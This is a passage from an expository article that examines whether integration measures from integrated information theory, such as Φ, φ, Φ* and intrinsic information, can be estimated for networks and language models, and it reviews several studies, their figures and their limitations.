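Finally, a table of activations describes the numbers in a software model. Those numbers are the same, apart from rounding, whether the model is computed on a graphics processor, on an ordinary processor or with pencil and paper, so each measure gives the same score in all three cases. But IIT applies to the physical components, which are different in each case.

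### Testing the measures against exact values

Nilsen and colleagues generated 2,032 random networks of three to six units. The networks had no noise, and a unit switched on if its active excitatory inputs outnumbered its active inhibitory ones. They used IIT 3.0, whose Φ measures how much a system's whole cause-effect structure changes when the system is divided. This Φ differs from both φ and Φ in IIT 4.0.

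They set each network to every possible state in turn and let it run to produce recordings. They compared each measure based on recordings with the network's highest Φ in any state, because these measures give one value per network. The table gives the rank correlations, which would be 1 if a measure put the networks in the same order as Φ.

| Measure | Rank correlation with highest Φ |
|---|---|
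| Highest Φ by the 2008 version of IIT | 0.84 |
| Number of states the network can reach | 0.83 |
| Decoder-based Φ* | 0.82 |
| Compressibility of the recording (Lempel–Ziv) | 0.72 |
| Entropy of the visited states | 0.71 |
| Stochastic interaction | 0.54 |
| Mutual information | 0.31 |

The first two measures in the table require the full transition probability matrix, so Φ* is the best of the measures that an analyst could compute from a recording. This result supports the earlier judgement, based on simulations of linear networks, that Φ* is more promising than stochastic interaction.

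However, many networks had a highest Φ of exactly 0 or 1. A value of 0 means the network is reducible to parts, and a value of 1 usually meant its core was a simple one-way loop. Without these networks, the correlation fell to 0.70 for both Φ* and the number of reachable states, and to 0.62 for compressibility. Much of the agreement therefore came from differences between a few simple types of network.

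Network size may account for some of the rest. The correlations pool networks of all sizes, and average Φ rose from 0.015 for three units to 0.386 for six. The number of reachable states also tends to rise with size, since three units have 8 possible states and six have 64. A measure that mostly tracked size would do well in this test but would be useless for comparing two checkpoints of the same network.

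A low score on most of the measures, including Φ*, was a fairly good sign of low Φ, but Φ varied widely among networks with high scores. One group had high Φ* but low Φ. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that one-way influence may partly explain this, because Φ* can be positive when influence runs in only one direction, as stochastic interaction was in the earlier two-unit example.

Nilsen and colleagues conclude that some of these measures could help compare groups of networks but are unreliable for individual ones. Even that may be too optimistic for language models. The recordings in their study covered every possible state of the networks, including many that the networks would never have reached unaided, and no set of prompts could come close to covering every state of a language model. Their networks were also deterministic and binary, so they didn't test the Gaussian formulas that most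 analysts use.

### Two networks with the same behaviour and different φ

He and colleagues asked what an experiment can reveal about φ. Their main example is a pair of four-unit networks. In the first, each unit indicates whether an odd number of the other three were on, and is correct with probability between 0.78 and 0.85. The second is a feed-forward chain. Its first unit is on or off with equal probability, and each later unit copies the one before it with a reliability of 0.697.

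In both networks, the experimenter sets the first unit and reads an output two steps later. In the recurrent network, the first unit's starting state reaches the output by three routes. Every other unit's starting state arrives by two routes and cancels out, because adding the same bit twice never changes whether a total is odd. The output therefore depends only on the first unit's starting state and the noise. A unit that is correct with probability p has a fidelity of 2p − 1. The four fidelities are 0.56, 0.60, 0.66 and 0.70, and their product is 0.155, so the output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or 57.8%. The chain's two links each have a fidelity of 0.394, which gives the same product and therefore the same probability.

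The two networks therefore have identical input–output behaviour at this delay, but φ is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. He and his colleagues prove that any network of this kind has a feed-forward equivalent for any chosen delay. The equivalent needs a separate copy of all the units for every time step, so it can be much larger.

Recording from inside the networks quickly distinguishes them. With a sensor that gave wrong readings 10% of the time, it took about 17 trials to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the right network when recording one interior unit, and about four trials when recording all four units. This example rules out inferring φ from what a model writes, but it doesn't rule out integration measures, because they use internal activations.

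### Missing units, jumps and good fits

Internal recordings can also leave φ uncertain. In the earlier example of an unrecorded unit, two mechanisms with identical recordings could differ in φ by 1.13 bits. Because the recordings can't distinguish them, a valid 95% confidence interval for φ must contain each value at least 95% of the time, and therefore both at least 90% of the time. Its average width is then at least 0.9 × 1.13 = 1.02 bits, however much data the analyst collects.

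The 1.02-bit figure depends on a special case in which all four units can be exactly equally reliable. For recorded units with reliabilities of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.83, the minimum width is about 0.30 bits if the hidden unit doesn't exactly match the weakest of them. That is still more than the φ of the recurrent network above.

He and colleagues then tested whether an experimenter could tell which of two conditions had the higher φ when only the hidden unit differed. The true difference was 0.24 bits. Recording three units after one step never gave the answer in 256 simulated experiments, even with four times the original budget. Recording all four units gave the right answer every time. Recording three units after two steps worked every time with the larger budget but never with the smaller one. An analyst who records a model's attention heads but not its MLPs leaves out far more than one unit,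 although nobody has calculated how much uncertainty this causes in a network of that size.

Another difficulty is that a small change in the network can make φ jump, because IIT chooses the cut with the smallest loss per severed connection but sets φ by the total loss. Suppose each unit in the recurrent network has a reliability of 0.822. Severing the three inputs of one unit loses 0.33 bits, and severing all twelve connections loses 1.31. Both cuts lose 0.109 bits per connection. IIT breaks ties by choosing the cut with the larger total, which the newer cap on φ reduces to 1.13 bits. If one unit becomes even slightly less reliable than the others, severing its inputs loses the least per connection, and φ falls to 0.33 bits.

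Such jumps are common. He and colleagues gradually changed the parameters of hundreds of random networks along 1,976 random paths and found 849 jumps, 99% of which changed φ by 25% to 100%. Gaussian measures across a fixed division change continuously with the covariances, so they cannot reproduce these jumps. The problem seems to affect φ more than Φ. When He and colleagues lowered one reliability by 0.0001 in the example above, φ fell by 71% but the full cause-effect structure changed by only 0.02%.

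Jumps also undermine the workaround of fitting a model of the transitions and calculating φ from it, because a model can predict accurately and still give the wrong φ. He and colleagues tried this with models of the correct form and 262,144 transitions from simulated interventions. The fitted models' predictions were within 0.00004 nats per transition of the true network's, yet 1% of the fits gave a φ that was wrong by more than 20%. In one example, the fitted φ was more than 2.5 times the true value for part of the training.

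A lower bound on φ is a more realistic goal than an exact value. In a network of four equally reliable units, direct estimates from slightly different data could miss by 0.80 bits, but 65,536 transitions were enough to show that φ exceeded 0.31 in every simulated dataset. Even in a network this small, obtaining the bound required setting and recording every unit.

### What the same authors measured in larger networks

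For networks with real-valued activations, He and colleagues replaced φ with circuit size. They run a network on two inputs that have different correct answers, then copy the activations of a few units from the second run into the first. Circuit size is the smallest number of units they must copy for the network to give the second answer more than, say, 90% of the time.

Thirty recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, were trained to report whether a sequence contained an odd number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but ten had a circuit size of two, nineteen had a circuit size of three and one had a circuit size of four. Similarly, GPT-2 small needed three attention heads to carry the answer in a task that involved identifying a person in a sentence, while five models with the same architecture needed two each. In seven newer language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters,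 tests confirmed 220 of 223 claims about how many heads were sufficient.

None of this measures φ. A set of heads can together carry an answer without affecting one another. In GPT-2 small, copying the best single head worked 7% of the time, the best pair 47% and the best three 91%. The success rate could rise this steeply without synergy, because each trial counts only as a success or a failure. If each head moves the model a third of the way towards the other answer, no single head will succeed, even though their effects simply add up.

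The results show that researchers can test causal claims about large networks by intervention. They also support the idea that equally accurate networks can work differently inside.

### Proxies and approximations

Barrett and colleagues argue that researchers have computed only proxies for the Φ of real physical systems, because an approximation must have a known bound on its error. Newton's theory of gravity approximates a rocket's path, because physicists can work out how far its prediction could differ from general relativity's. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for living standards, because no formula links the two.

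An estimate can approximate one quantity and be only a proxy for another. Barrett and colleagues give the example of transfer entropy between two electrical recordings from the scalp. With enough data, estimates converge on the true transfer entropy between the recordings, but this is only a proxy for the information passing between the brain regions underneath. Likewise, collecting more activations brings an estimate of whole-minus-sum Φ closer to its true value, but not necessarily closer to IIT's Φ.

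They also argue that for real systems there is no definite Φ to approximate. IIT needs the probability of each next state given only the present one, at every grain, but at some grains that probability also depends on earlier states. Suppose three binary units form a ring in which B copies A, C copies B and A copies C. An observer who groups A and B together sees only how many of them are on. If one of them is on and C is off, the next state depends on which one it is. The present coarse state doesn't show which, but an earlier one might, because if C was on a moment ago, A must be on now. Barrett and colleagues consider assuming that all histories are equally likely, but report that the result doesn't always converge as the history gets longer.

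Defenders of IIT can reply that the coarse probabilities should come from interventions on the finest units. In the ring, an experimenter would set A on in half the trials and B on in the other half, so each next state would have a probability of one half. This works if somebody knows what the finest units are. Barrett and colleagues point out that researchers assume the components of their toy systems are indivisible, whereas a neuron can be divided many times, down to individual particles. They also note that the most successful theories in physics describe continuous fields, and think IIT would have to be reformulated to match.

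The reply works better for an artificial network than for a brain, because the network's designer specifies its smallest units and exactly how they update. But this holds for the network as a mathematical object, not for the chip that runs it, which is as much a physical system as a neuron is.

Real approximations of Φ exist for tiny simulated networks. Nilsen and colleagues tested a shortcut that considers only cuts isolating a single unit, which never underestimates Φ because it searches fewer cuts for the minimum. Another shortcut calculates Φ only for the whole network and never overestimates it, because IIT takes the maximum over all sets of units. Across individual states, their correlations with exact Φ were 0.999 and 0.94, respectively. But both need the full transition matrix and take exponentially longer as the network grows, so they can handle networks only a few units larger than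 exact calculation can.

### Hardware and feed-forward networks

IIT's developers hold that Φ is a property of the physical machine, whatever software it runs. In 2024, Graham Findlay, Tononi and colleagues analysed a simple stored-program computer, built from logic units, that exactly simulates another small system. The two systems are functionally equivalent, but under IIT they have different cause-effect structures. The researchers concluded that a computer could simulate a brain's behaviour without having the brain's experience.

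On this reasoning, a software unit is not a separate thing with its own causal powers. On a graphics processor, an activation is a number in memory, and the same circuits process thousands of such numbers in turn. If this is right, every measure in the earlier sections describes the wrong object. The best reply is that the pattern of computation matters, rather than the causal powers of the hardware. This view is reasonable, but it gives up one of IIT's central claims, so anyone who holds it needs a separate reason to care about the Φ of a computation. He et al. simply treat a network's units as the causal substrate, as IIT's own worked examples do. On a chip with a separate physical circuit for each unit, the software and hardware descriptions would be much closer.

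According to *Can "Consciousness" Be Observed from Large Language Model (LLM) Internal States?* (Li, 2025), Findlay and colleagues also argue that language models have low Φ because they are feed-forward. A single pass through a transformer is feed-forward, but during text generation the cache and each new token influence later steps. Whether this influence counts as feedback depends on where the analyst draws the system's boundary and how long a time step is.

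The two arguments are also hard to use together. If Φ depends only on the hardware, the software's architecture doesn't determine it, because a feed-forward model and a recurrent one can run on the same chip, whose circuits contain plenty of physical feedback. Using the architecture to determine Φ treats the software as the system after all. A consistent defender of IIT should rely on the hardware argument and treat "transformers are feed-forward" as, at most, a statement about an idealised machine built to match the architecture diagram.

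Feed-forward twins also raise a problem for IIT itself. In 2019, Adrien Doerig and colleagues put forward the unfolding argument, which says that no experiment could support IIT's distinction between a recurrent system and a feed-forward one with the same behaviour. The reply from He and colleagues is that behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two, but one internal recording can. This shows that φ can be studied by experiment, at least in small systems. It doesn't fully answer the argument, because scientists learn which systems are conscious largely from what those systems report, and the twins give the same reports. Showing that one has a φ of 0.28 and the other zero doesn't show that only the first is conscious.

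### Whether a measure has to track Φ

Defenders of weak IIT can accept most of these objections, because they don't need a measure to equal Φ or even to correlate with it. Their best example is the perturbational complexity index, which measures how varied the brain's electrical response is to a magnetic pulse. The index is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakefulness, and doctors have used it to assess patients with brain injuries. Barrett and colleagues call it the most successful proxy for Φ, and doubt that anyone would have developed it without some version of IIT. They add that its success is compatible with both weak and strong IIT, and arguably with rival theories.

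Proponents of IIT can object that such a measure leaves out most of the theory. Barrett and colleagues estimate that proxies reflect at most two of its six basic properties of experience, so a successful proxy is weak evidence for the rest. This is a good objection to using the index as proof of strong IIT, but not to using it in hospitals.

This approach is harder to apply to artificial networks. Researchers could check the perturbational complexity index against people who were clearly awake or anaesthetised, but there are no comparable known cases among language models, so a measure can't be validated in the same way. It can still be useful for predicting something observable, such as which attention heads matter for a task or which agent will earn the most reward. Those predictions don't depend on Φ, and a correlation with Φ in six-unit networks would add little support for them.

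### Calculating Φ itself from language-model data

Some researchers have tried to avoid proxies by reducing a language model's activations to a system small enough for IIT's own formulas. Li took questions from existing tests of theory of mind (the ability to work out what other people believe or want), along with answers that had been given to them, and fed both into language models. The model produces one vector per token, and Li treats each dimension of the vector as a node in a network and each token as a time step. Li then checks whether quantities from IIT 3.0 and 4.0 reflect differences in how well the tests were answered.

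Li found no statistically significant signs of consciousness in these sequences, although some patterns appeared when Li rearranged the data. This null result is weak evidence about consciousness, because a person's Φ need not rise when they read a better answer. Neither a difference nor the lack of one would show whether a reader is conscious. Li also describes the network of dimensions as independent of the model's architecture and says that the language model itself cannot experience what it generates.

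Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026), in *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, describe a similar reduction in more detail, crediting Li for the approach, and use the result as a reward for training. Their method has four steps:

1. Adjust the vectors of the generated tokens to take account of the prompt, using an attention mechanism.
2. Reduce each vector to a few principal components, which become the units.
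3. Set each unit to 1 if it is above the mean and to 0 otherwise.
4. Count how often each binary state follows each other state from one token to the next, and convert the counts to probabilities.

This gives a transition matrix that PyPhi can analyse. Computing limits restricted the Φ reward to three units, or eight possible states. In tests on a small Qwen model solving GSM8K problems, adding this reward had little effect. Accuracy was about the same in every version, and training for accuracy alone shortened the answers more than any version with Φ did.

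Akbari and colleagues then switched to a reward based on intrinsic information, the quantity that IIT uses to pick out a system's cause and effect states before any partition. This reward produced the paper's main result, answers up to 31% shorter. Intrinsic information doesn't measure integration, since two units that each perfectly copy their own last state have 2 bits of it about their next state but a φ of zero.

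Training with the new reward shortened answers, but also left the model less accurate than training for accuracy alone. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the model trained with four units averaged 3,988 tokens per answer and got 23% right, compared with 5,753 tokens and 17% for the original model. Training the same model for accuracy alone raised its score to 40%, with answers averaging 5,172 tokens. The gap was much smaller on MATH-500, where accuracy was 89% with the new reward and 90% with accuracy training.

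The way transitions were counted had a large effect on answer length in the preliminary tests. A separate matrix for each answer shortened answers by about 60%, and a matrix for each prompt shortened them by over 30%. A single matrix for a whole batch made them 5% longer. One possible reason is that small samples make transitions look more predictable than they are. A state that occurs once has only one observed successor, so the matrix gives that transition a probability of 1. Shorter answers leave more states with few observations, which could raise the average reward per token. This may not be the full explanation, because the reward is a sum over tokens, which favours longer answers unless the later rescaling removes that effect. Still, a reward that tracked a stable property of the model should not depend so much on how the counts are pooled.

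PyPhi can calculate the correct Φ for the matrix it receives, but the matrix leaves out most of what IIT requires. Its units are directions in a space of activations, chosen for their variance and each reduced to two values. Its probabilities come from text the model happened to produce, so the matrix contains no information about states that never occurred. As with the pair of alternating units at the start of this section, systems with very different φ could produce the same counts. Akbari and colleagues also assume that every unit connects to every other, and the reduction omits the rest of the model, including the stored keys and values that affect each new token.

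Researchers could fix one of these problems by intervening on the model as it runs. They could push the chosen components above or below their means, in every combination, and record the components at the next token. They would need to repeat this in many contexts, because the stored keys and values could change the result. The matrix would then describe causal effects within the model, but only for a few directions at one grain, and for software instead of a chip.
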